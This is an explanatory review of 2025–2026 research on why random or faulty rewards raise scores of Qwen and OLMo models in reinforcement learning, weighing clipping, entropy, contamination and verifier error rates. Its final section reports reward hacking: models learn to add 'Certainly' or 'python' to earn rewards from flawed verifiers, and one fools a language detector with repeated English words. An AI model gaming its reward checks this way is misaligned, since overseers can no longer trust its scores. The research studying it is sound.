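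| From *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Mock Latin | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Only about 5 of the 19.4 points that the mock Latin added could have come from the increase in readable answers. Other irrelevant text doesn't always help, and the team can't explain why this passage does. The default prompt seems to make the model perform unusually badly, in a way that many different changes can fix.

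After 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards, the model with its default prompt scored only 2 points higher than the untrained model did with the mock Latin prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each of these prompts, using correct, format and random rewards. The runs with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompt ended at similar scores. This supports the team's claim that their findings hold across prompts, but only for final scores, because the size of each run's gain depends on its starting score.

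### What the team claimed, then and later

In the June 2025 version, Shao and colleagues wrote that training must somehow be bringing out reasoning learned in pretraining, and left the exact mechanism to future work. They limited this claim to the amounts of computing power that open projects use. They advised testing new rewards on several families of models and comparing them with format and random rewards.

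Shao and colleagues revised their paper on 25 February 2026 and later presented that version at the machine-learning conference ICML. The revision keeps the headline gains, but its abstract now offers clipping as the explanation, with code reasoning as a case study. It also states that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any real improvement in ability. The evidence on clipping is not conclusive, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the appendix by Shao and colleagues reports occasional high-scoring runs with clipping switched off. In their summary for ICML, Shao and colleagues recommend runs with spurious rewards as a routine control.

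Popular accounts often went further than the paper. Dom Rigby's notes, posted on 4 June 2025, present it as a challenge to the idea that training always needs carefully engineered rewards. His example of a "random" reward is a point for code in a certain format, which isn't random because it depends on what the model writes. The results don't support such a general lesson. For OLMo2-7B, only rewarding correct answers produced a real gain, and even on Qwen2.5-Math the bad rewards did little to improve AIME 2025 scores. In their slides, Shao and colleagues say they have not "solved RL".

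A one-day run on eight chips also can't show that reinforcement learning never teaches a model anything, because much larger runs may behave differently. In Interconnects, Lambert treats the result as strong support for elicitation in small academic runs, but he expected much larger runs to produce new behaviour. He guessed that OpenAI had used 1 to 3% of its computing power for o1 on training after pretraining, and 10 to 30% for o3, though he admitted that he had no real evidence for either figure.

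## June 2025 to 2026: the explanation from the training algorithm

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so if they reliably raise a model's score, something else in the training must cause the improvement. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which is part of the update rule. They point out that if the model gets most questions right, most of the penalized answers will be correct as well as most of the rewarded ones, because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. The model's existing accuracy therefore wouldn't explain the gain. For example, if 12 of 16 answers are correct and random rewards go to half the group, on average 6 correct answers are reinforced and 6 are penalized.

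### Why random pushes should cancel out

When a coin flip decides each reward, every rollout in a group has the same chance of being rewarded. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so each rollout's expected advantage is zero, whether the coin is fair or biased.

Without clipping, the push on a token is its advantage $A$ times $\nabla\rho$, the gradient of the probability ratio. The coin ignores the text, so the two are independent and the expected push is

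$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho]=0$$

Each update still moves the model in a direction that depends on the coin flips, so training without clipping is a random walk. By chance, some runs will end with a better model and others with a worse one.

### How clipping adds a direction

Clipping cancels some of these pushes, depending on how far the ratio $\rho$ has moved from 1. If the coin comes up heads, $A$ is positive and the token gets a push up, but only while $\rho$ is below $1+\varepsilon$. If it comes up tails, the token gets a push down, but only while $\rho$ is above $1-\varepsilon$. Averaging over the coin gives

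$$\text{expected push}=\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size, or about 0.48 for a fair coin and 16 answers. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so the expected push is down. Below the lower limit, it does the opposite. None of this can happen on the first of the eight updates that Shao and colleagues made from each batch, because the ratio is then exactly 1.

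So clipping pulls a token back towards its starting probability from either side. This favours common tokens, because they can't reach the upper limit. Shao and colleagues give an example with ε at 0.2. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never stops this token from rising, but it can push the token back up if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping pushes it back down once it gains more than 0.004.

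The rare token also gets a push up when its probability falls below 0.016, but the net push on rare tokens is downward. A model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay fixed, the rare token's score has to rise by 0.19 to pass the upper limit but fall by 0.23 to pass the lower one. Random score changes of equal size in both directions will therefore pass the upper limit more often. Common tokens gain the probability that rare tokens lose, so the model becomes more likely to produce what it already tended to produce.

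On this account, clipping pushes every model toward its dominant habit, which raises scores only if that habit tends to produce correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit was writing Python code, which went with higher accuracy. The same push would not help a model that usually writes code but does it badly.

DAPO had already described a similar effect with correct rewards. In Interconnects, Lambert quotes its observation that the upper clipping limit makes likely tokens easy to strengthen and holds unlikely ones down, so the answers in a group can become nearly identical. DAPO raised the upper limit to counter this. DeepSeek's ε = 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 would have had a similar effect, since a token with a probability of 0.02 could then rise to 0.22 before clipping stopped it. Lambert also warns that a faulty verifier may push a model towards whatever bias the training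 code has.

### What happened without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping out of action. They did this in three ways:

- deleting the clipping term from the code
- using all 1,024 answers in a single update, so that the ratio is always 1
- sampling only 128 answers at a time and making one update from them, which also keeps the ratio at 1

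The standard run with clipping gained about 21 points and wrote code more often. None of the three alternatives did the same over 650 steps. The average probability that the model assigned to its own tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, as expected from the derivation.

The team then repeated the runs with different random seeds. The runs with clipping showed consistent gains. Results without it varied widely, and although some runs reached high scores, there was no meaningful improvement on average. The paper plots these runs as curves but doesn't list their final scores.

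The other two methods gave steadier results and no gain, but they are weaker tests because they make only one update per step instead of eight. Their 650 updates correspond to about 81 steps of the standard run, which took 150 steps to gain 15.6 points, so these models may not have trained for long enough. Deleting the clipping term keeps the number of updates the same, so it's the fairest of the three comparisons. Its occasional high scores suggest that clipping isn't required for a gain but makes one more reliable.

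Two of the team's other results fit the clipping account badly. One is the run that rewarded only 0.1% of answers. Such a run has about one rewarded answer in each batch of 1,024, so nearly all the groups contribute nothing and the model has little reason to move between updates. Clipping should have had far fewer chances to act, yet the score still rose by at least 15 points. (Many optimizers keep some momentum from earlier updates, which could have moved the model enough for clipping to matter.)

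The other is Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote code in 92% of its answers before training and was much less accurate with code than without. Its score rose by at least 13 points with every reward the team tried. That includes random rewards, which should have kept the model writing bad code if clipping strengthens the dominant habit. Rewards for correct, majority and wrong answers all reduced its use of code, but the team doesn't report such a fall for random rewards. Some other habit must have improved, perhaps finishing answers or putting them in a readable form.

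### A challenge to the clipping account

In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same DeepScaleR questions, with the same learning rate, group size and clipping range, and repeated the runs with and without clipping. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

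They also tried stricter limits, with six runs each at ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones all ended at around 70% on MATH-500, however strict the limit was. With groups of 8 answers instead of 16, most runs improved, but less steadily.

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping happens too rarely to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their runs on this model, it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%, or roughly four tokens in an answer of 4,096. They also derived a bound on how much the upper limit can change the objective. With their settings, and assuming that no token has a probability below one in a million, the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

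The bound doesn't establish that, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. The unclipped part is large but random, so it mostly cancels over a long run. A 300-step run has 2,400 updates. Random pushes of size 1 would typically move the model a distance of about 49 (the square root of 2,400), while a steady push 1/17 as large would move it 141. This is the most favourable case for clipping, because it assumes that all the corrections point the same way, and they won't. But it shows that we can't tell from a ratio of 17 which part matters more.

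The derivation also replaces the series of real updates with a single idealized update, whose step size is the optimizer's learning rate. So the repeated runs are much better evidence against the clipping explanation than the bound is.

### Entropy

Chen and colleagues give clipping a different role, which is to lower the model's entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the things it could write:

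$$H=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. A model that chooses evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). One that chooses the first answer 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time has an entropy of 0.20, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

In their runs with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Random changes to a model's scores can raise entropy on average when the model already strongly favors one answer. Suppose it gives one answer a 95% probability and another 5%, and a coin flip moves the raw score of the likelier answer up or down by 1. The probabilities become either 98% and 2%, with an entropy of 0.09, or 87% and 13%, with an entropy of 0.38. The average entropy is 0.24, up from 0.20 before the change. If the two answers start out equally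 likely, a change in either direction lowers the entropy.

In the two-answer case, random pushes lower entropy when the likelier answer has a probability below about 0.82 and raise it when the probability is higher. Chen and colleagues extended this calculation to real answers by sampling 64 answers to each of 500 training questions. On 358 of the questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's probabilities were skewed enough for random pushes to raise entropy, which matches what happened in the unclipped runs.

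This part of their work matches that of Shao and colleagues, who found that clipping raised the average probability of the model's tokens. Both groups find that clipping makes the model favor outputs it was already likely to produce, but they disagree about whether this raises scores.

Chen and colleagues have good evidence that lower entropy needn't improve a model's score. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME contests, clipping lowered entropy as before, but the score fluctuated over 20 passes through the data with little improvement. Without clipping, entropy rose on the same questions, and some runs improved while others got worse. This is evidence against treating low entropy as a goal in itself, as some methods that reward a model's own confidence do. It's less of a problem for Shao and colleagues, who claim only that concentration helps when the model's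 dominant habit is a good one, which it probably isn't on questions the model usually gets wrong.

### Gains in other models

Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in two models besides Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and present them as evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen-Math models. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, so its gains aren't evidence about other developers' models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150, when its gradients became enormous. With clipping, the score improved and didn't collapse.

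The starting score of 65.6% looks low. DeepSeek had reported 89.1% for this model on the same test, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues allowed only 8,192, and distilled models write long answers. Before training, many answers probably reached this limit before they were finished, so some of the 11-point gain may have come from answers becoming short enough to fit.

They are also inconsistent about whether this model had seen the test questions. In the main text, they say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they describe the Llama family as uncontaminated. The result therefore can't rule out contamination, the rival explanation that Wu and colleagues favour.

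To explain which models gain, Chen and colleagues look at how much damage random rewards do. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With a correct reward, each of the 12 gets 1 when the group's average is 0.75, so together they stand 12 × 0.25 = 3 points above average. A random reward takes some of that away by rewarding wrong answers and missing correct ones. In general, if $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected loss and its variance are

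$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

With 8 correct answers out of 16, the expected loss is 4 points and the standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the expected loss falls to 1.75 points and the standard deviation to 0.66. Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger model suffers less damage and is more likely to improve. They add that, in a strong model, more of the damage comes from missing correct answers and less from rewarding wrong ones.

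The variance formula does explain their observation that scores fluctuated less in models that started near 70% than in those that started near 50%. It may also explain why the random-reward runs by Shao and colleagues tended to stay at a high score once they reached it. But it can't explain why scores would rise. With 12 correct answers out of 16, a correct reward gives them a lead of 3 points, and the expected loss is also 3. The two are equal for every value of $n$, so random rewards give correct answers no expected lead, whether the model is strong or weak. The formulas are also symmetrical, so a model with 4 correct answers has the same expected loss as one with 12.

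Strength doesn't predict the earlier results very well either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B started only 5 points apart on MATH-500, at 36.8% and 41.6%, but random rewards helped only the Qwen model. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B was much stronger than either and barely changed with random rewards. Strength may well matter among models of the same type, since both groups found that random rewards did less for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than for the 7B version.

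### Which disagreements are real

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping | consistent gains | some runs gain, some don't |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B without clipping | no gain on average, wide variation | scores often rise |
| Effect of clipping on the model's outputs | token probabilities rise | entropy falls |
| Llama models | little gain or a loss | a gain in a distilled model |

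The findings in the last row only appear to conflict, because Shao and colleagues tested ordinary Llama models, while Chen and colleagues tested one that had already learned long reasoning from R1. Both groups accept that random rewards reduce the scores of ordinary Llama models. In the third row, the two groups agree but use different terms.

The results in the first two rows really conflict, because both groups trained the same model on the same questions with settings that were meant to match. Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompts may explain the difference, because they believe Shao's team left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. They seem to be mistaken, since Shao and colleagues list Alibaba's default prompt, which includes that instruction, as the one for their main runs.

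A difference in the number of updates per batch is a more promising explanation, because clipping can take effect only after the first update. Shao and colleagues specify 128 answers per update and 1,024 per batch. Chen and colleagues give "a batch size of 128", which could mean answers or questions. Differences in the training software could also matter. Results vary so much between runs that the two groups, with only a few seeds each, could also have reached different results by chance.

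A third group, Oertell and colleagues, had already found that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm, according to Chen and colleagues' summary of the group's 2025 blog post, *Heuristics Considered Harmful*. But Oertell's group trained on MATH instead of DeepScaleR, limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and used a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size. The lower learning rate changes the model less in each update, which would weaken both the random walk and any bias from clipping. The result therefore suggests that the effect is fragile, but it doesn't test the explanation.

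Shao's team called the clipping account a conjecture in June 2025, but their February 2026 revision and ICML summary present it as the explanation. Clipping strengthens a model's existing tendencies, and this probably contributed to the gains in their runs. But random drift can also produce gains without clipping, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one they now make.

Another paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), attributes the gains to memorized answers and identifies layers that it describes as switching the model from reasoning to recall. This explanation is compatible with a role for clipping, because an update rule that strengthens existing behaviors could strengthen recall just as it strengthens code writing.

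## July 2025 to 2026: the explanation from contaminated test questions

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues argued that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 questions and their solutions in pretraining, so training with random rewards only had to make it recall the solutions more often. They had repeated part of the experiment by Shao and colleagues and also found that random and wrong-answer rewards raised this model's MATH-500 score but didn't help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reasoned that either Qwen had memorized the test or it was better at mathematics than Llama.

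### Finishing half a question

To look for memorization, the group gave each model only the opening of a test question and let it continue. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole-number divisors a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab has if a and b are different prime numbers greater than 2. Given only "Suppose a and b are different prime numbers greater than", Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the question word for word. It then simplified the expression to 2ab, gave the correct answer of 8, and added a Python program to confirm it. Nobody could guess that expression from the opening words, so the model had almost certainly seen the problem before.

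The table gives results, in percent, for models shown the first 60% of each question. A completion counts only if it matches the original exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer | Llama-3.1-8B completes the question | Llama-3.1-8B gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
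| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench has 100 problems and came out after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The contrast between the model's results on old and new tests is hard to explain without contamination. On AIME 2024, it got four of the 30 answers right when given the whole question, and also four when given only 40% of it.

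The model could complete a question from memory and then solve it without having memorized the answer. Given full questions and no chat template, the model scores 72.2% on MATH-500. If it solved the completed questions at that rate, it would get about 39% of the answers right, but it got 53.6% right. Either it does better on problems it has memorized, or many of its failed completions differed only trivially from the original. The first would suggest that it memorized solutions too.

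The test can also miss contamination. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions, but the chat-tuned Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8%. Chat tuning probably made the model less likely to continue a question, without removing what it had learned. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a chat-tuned model wasn't trained on the test questions.

Memorized questions are unlikely to explain the gains on Minerva Math. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the test's 272 questions, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models, they found that correct rewards had raised scores by 13 to 18 points.

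### Arithmetic that no model has seen

For a test that couldn't have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using 1 to 20 randomly chosen operations. It has 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem is

$$18^2\Big/\frac{34}{8}+\frac{89}{4}-\frac{49}{9}\times\frac{56}{4}+62^2$$

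which comes to about 3866.263.

A model rarely gets every decimal place right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always be 0. The group used a graded reward instead. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, it is

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},1\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 3866 earns about 0.87. An answer of 3900 still earns about 0.50 because its relative error is small, while an answer of 0 earns nothing.

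The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the trained model's average reward passed what the untrained model averaged when scored on the best of 16 tries at each problem. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which the group attributes to the model learning the answer format, and these gains gradually disappeared at ten steps. Inverted rewards, which replace each reward $r$ with $1-r$, quickly ruined the model's performance.

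The result for correct rewards is the most useful one here because it shows a real improvement on problems the model can't have memorized, although 16 tries is too few to settle the dispute about new abilities. The collapse with inverted rewards is less informative because the inverted reward is highest for the largest errors, while Shao and colleagues' wrong-answer reward required one particular wrong answer, often close to the correct one.

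### Does clean arithmetic rule out the alternatives?

Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematical ability can't explain the gains on MATH-500, because the same model gained so little from random rewards on the uncontaminated problems of RandomCalculation. But the two sets differ in other ways. RandomCalculation's problems require long decimal calculations and no interpretation of words, its reward gives partial credit, and the model was trained and tested on the same narrow kind of problem. A closer comparison would use newly written word problems as difficult as those in MATH-500.

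The group also compared each model's answers before and after training, measuring the shared text on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both lengths of RandomCalculation. The group takes the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. But the overlap was similar with correct rewards, at 0.56 on MATH-500 and about 0.2 on RandomCalculation, so most of the difference comes from the type of problem, not the reward.

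Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers. The untrained model already gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, while a typical probability on ten-step arithmetic was about 0.5. With ε at 0.2, a token at 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6, but clipping can't stop a very likely token from becoming more likely. They argue that clipping therefore keeps strengthening the memorized answers but does little for the arithmetic.

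On this account, contamination and clipping work together. But a token can also be likely because the problem is easy, so by the same argument, random rewards should help on easy problems the model has never seen.

When a model switches to writing code, it may partly be recalling memorized solutions. Several of the printed completions include Python programs with predicted outputs, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained test problems together with such solutions.

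Chen and colleagues object that contamination doesn't account for the gains, because random rewards helped their distilled Llama model but did much less for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test questions. (The Llama model may have seen them too.)

### Looking for recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, published in January 2026 and later presented at ICML, looks for signs of recall in the model's internal computations. It compares the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. It labels questions "leaked" if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, and "stable" if the model got them right both times. On MATH-500, 128 questions changed from wrong to right.

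That definition assumes much of what the paper tries to show. An answer can also change from wrong to right because the model starts finishing its answers or writing them in a readable form. In a later experiment on leaked MATH-500 questions, the untrained model scored 78%, though by definition it should have scored 0. It could evidently already solve most of these questions, so its original failures were probably due in large part to chance or the test conditions.

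Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and 2 if the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The paper's main observation, which it calls the "Perplexity Paradox", is that Qwen's perplexity on correct MATH-500 answers fell during training with wrong-answer rewards, while its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen's result fits recall, since the model became surer of correct answers while becoming worse at predicting text in general. It would also fit Qwen becoming better at solving the problems, because the reward never trains it to predict the questions.

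The researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to locate the change. The model has 28 layers, each of which revises the result of the one before. Copying recovered most of the trained model's accuracy up to layer 20 but stopped working at layer 21. They conclude from this and other measurements that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

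They then put the original weights back into parts of the trained model. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, which undid 12 of the 20 points that training had added. Resetting layers 21 and 22 lowered it to 92%. Results hardly changed on stable questions or on LiveMathBench. This is causal evidence that those layers hold part of what training changed, but it doesn't show that the change consists of recall. Resetting layers 18 to 20 had a larger effect on Minerva Math, where accuracy fell from 88% to 72%. The paper treats Minerva Math as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues had found that the untrained model could complete only one of its questions.

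Two further experiments changed the activity of individual neurons. In one, the researchers turned ten neurons in layer 18 up or down, which raised accuracy by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. They chose these neurons partly because their output favoured the correct answer's tokens, so turning them up would probably help whether the model was recalling the answer or reasoning towards it.

The other experiment used a detector to flag questions that looked leaked, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only for those. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 leaked questions, and the model then got 19 of those 79 wrong, leaving 109 of the 128 gains intact. The detector flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so we can't tell from the unchanged scores there whether weakening these neurons would also harm ordinary reasoning.

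The evidence from Qwen3-8B is mixed. Its scores rose a lot after training that rewarded wrong answers, and it could complete test questions, though training changed its completions less than it had for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its weights showed a similar pattern of change, but at layer 33. Copying activations between the trained and untrained versions produced no peak in the middle layers, and the results resembled those for Llama and OLMo. The paper takes this as a sign of weaker recall. But if Qwen3-8B improved greatly without the supposed trigger, the trigger isn't necessary for large gains. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model fits the theory better, because resetting layers 18 to 20 reduced its correct answers on 38 leaked questions from 15 to 1.

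The paper makes it plausible that recall contributes to the gains on MATH-500. Its interventions show where much of the change occurs but don't clearly separate recall from better reasoning, so the paper doesn't establish that recall is the main cause.

### Models with open pretraining data

Outsiders can check what OLMo's pretraining data contains, but they can only infer what is in Qwen's because Alibaba hasn't published it. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes RL-Zero, a set of reinforcement-learning runs that start from the 7B base model. Ai2 collected 13,300 mathematics problems for training and removed any that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests. Correct rewards then raised scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and also raised pass@32.

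As a control, Ai2 trained the same base model with random rewards. The model's benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Ai2 presents this as evidence that it had removed the test questions from the pretraining data.

The result fits the contamination explanation, but it also fits others. Shao and colleagues had already found that random rewards did not improve OLMo2-7B, which never wrote code in its answers. Ai2 also chose simple prompts on which the untrained model did well, and removed special formatting from the test prompts. That left less room for training to raise scores by making up for a bad prompt, which probably inflated the gains on Qwen.

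*Probe with Participation Trophies*, published in September 2026, gives a stronger reason for caution. It tests saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of them. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. A slightly later version had also gone through 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a final stage of pretraining on selected, more task-focused text. It solved 13.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight random-reward runs from this version ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

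The model can't have memorized answers to problems that didn't exist, though it may well have practised similar ones in mid-training. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains without contaminated test questions. But the average change varied widely across twelve mid-training versions, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them. OLMo-3-7B also showed large gains late in its mid-training. So neither Ai2's null result nor a gain from random rewards can establish whether a test is contaminated.

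In another experiment, the researchers replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the working and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, one version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Since the training prompts contained no problems to solve or remember, the model must have changed how it responds to such instructions. The researchers concede that this change may only be a better way of generating answers.

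It also bears on the idea that random rewards help accurate models because fewer of their wrong answers get rewarded. The researchers stored a set of answers with random rewards attached and used it to train both the version from the end of pretraining and the early mid-training version. When the mid-training version had written the answers, the end-of-pretraining version gained an average of 2.9 points and the mid-training version gained 13.7. Both learned from the same mistakes, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

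### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized test answers | Random rewards help on leaked questions and not on new ones | Little gain on RandomCalculation, AIME 2025 or Olmo 3's tests, but large gains in some OLMo-2 runs on new problems |
| Clipping | Gains disappear without clipping | Shao and colleagues found no average gain without it, while Chen and colleagues often found one |
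| A useful habit, such as writing code | Gains disappear if training suppresses the habit | True for the format reward but not for the wrong-answer reward; untested for random rewards |
| A poor starting prompt | Little gain over the untrained model with a better prompt | Random rewards ended only 2 points above the mock-Latin prompt |
| Model accuracy | More accurate models gain more, and models trained on the same answers gain equally | A distilled Llama gained and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not, but two OLMo-2 versions gained unequally from the same answers |

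These explanations are compatible, and none accounts for all the results alone. Contamination is well established for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but it is unclear how much of the 21-point gain from random rewards it explains.

A test that takes fairly little work could narrow that down. Given 60% of the text, the untrained model completes 273 of the 500 questions and fails on the other 227. If random rewards mainly bring out memorized answers, the gains should be mostly on the 273 it completes, after allowing for differences in difficulty. If they mainly fix the prompt or encourage code, both groups should improve. Neither Wu and colleagues nor *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports this comparison.

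## 2026: controlled tests of faulty rewards

The effects of random rewards were hard to study on contest mathematics because researchers could not be sure what the models had memorized or how much a bad prompt was lowering their scores. In 2026 several groups moved to tasks where they could choose the errors in the reward and measure the model's true performance.

### Error rates and J

A verifier makes a false positive when it rewards a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Youden's index, J, combines them:

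$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

J is also the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. A verifier with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives rewards 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J = 0.6. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that is always wrong has J = −1. Random rewards have J = 0, whether the chance of a reward is one in two or one in 1,000, because correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded.

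Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to GRPO. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and the verifier has the 10% and 30% error rates above. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49, so the average advantage of a correct answer is 0.6/0.49 ≈ 1.22 higher than that of a wrong one. With a perfect verifier the difference would be 1/0.5 = 2. The faulty verifier therefore gives about 61% of the clean signal. If $p$ is the model's chance of answering wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then $p$ changes at the rate

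$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors in the reward only affect how long that takes. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

The group tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But real runs end before the slower ones catch up. In Gupta and Joshi's comparison table, the clean run reaches 20.8, while runs at J = 0.3 reach 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives. That difference is consistent with the formula, because $\sigma$ depends on the mix of errors. When a model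 is usually wrong, false positives make the rewards vary more, which weakens the signal.

By this theory, rewards assigned by coin flip should not teach a model anything, so the 21-point gain that Shao and colleagues reported is anomalous. The basic derivation leaves out clipping, which they proposed as the explanation. Their 24-point gain from a wrong-answer reward is even stranger, because that scheme was meant to reward only a particular wrong answer, which makes J negative.

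### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens when they aren't. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error depends on something else in the question or the answer, such as a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

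The group used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can generate without limit and check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant. In the runs with false positives, every correct answer still earned its reward, and some wrong answers earned it too. The table shows how many new problems the models solved in one attempt, in percent:

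| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
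| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

(The untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, so much of the gain from clean training may come from steadier sampling.)

Random errors did modest damage, and the models learned to avoid the formatting mark. Egashira and colleagues also tried rejecting every answer written in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

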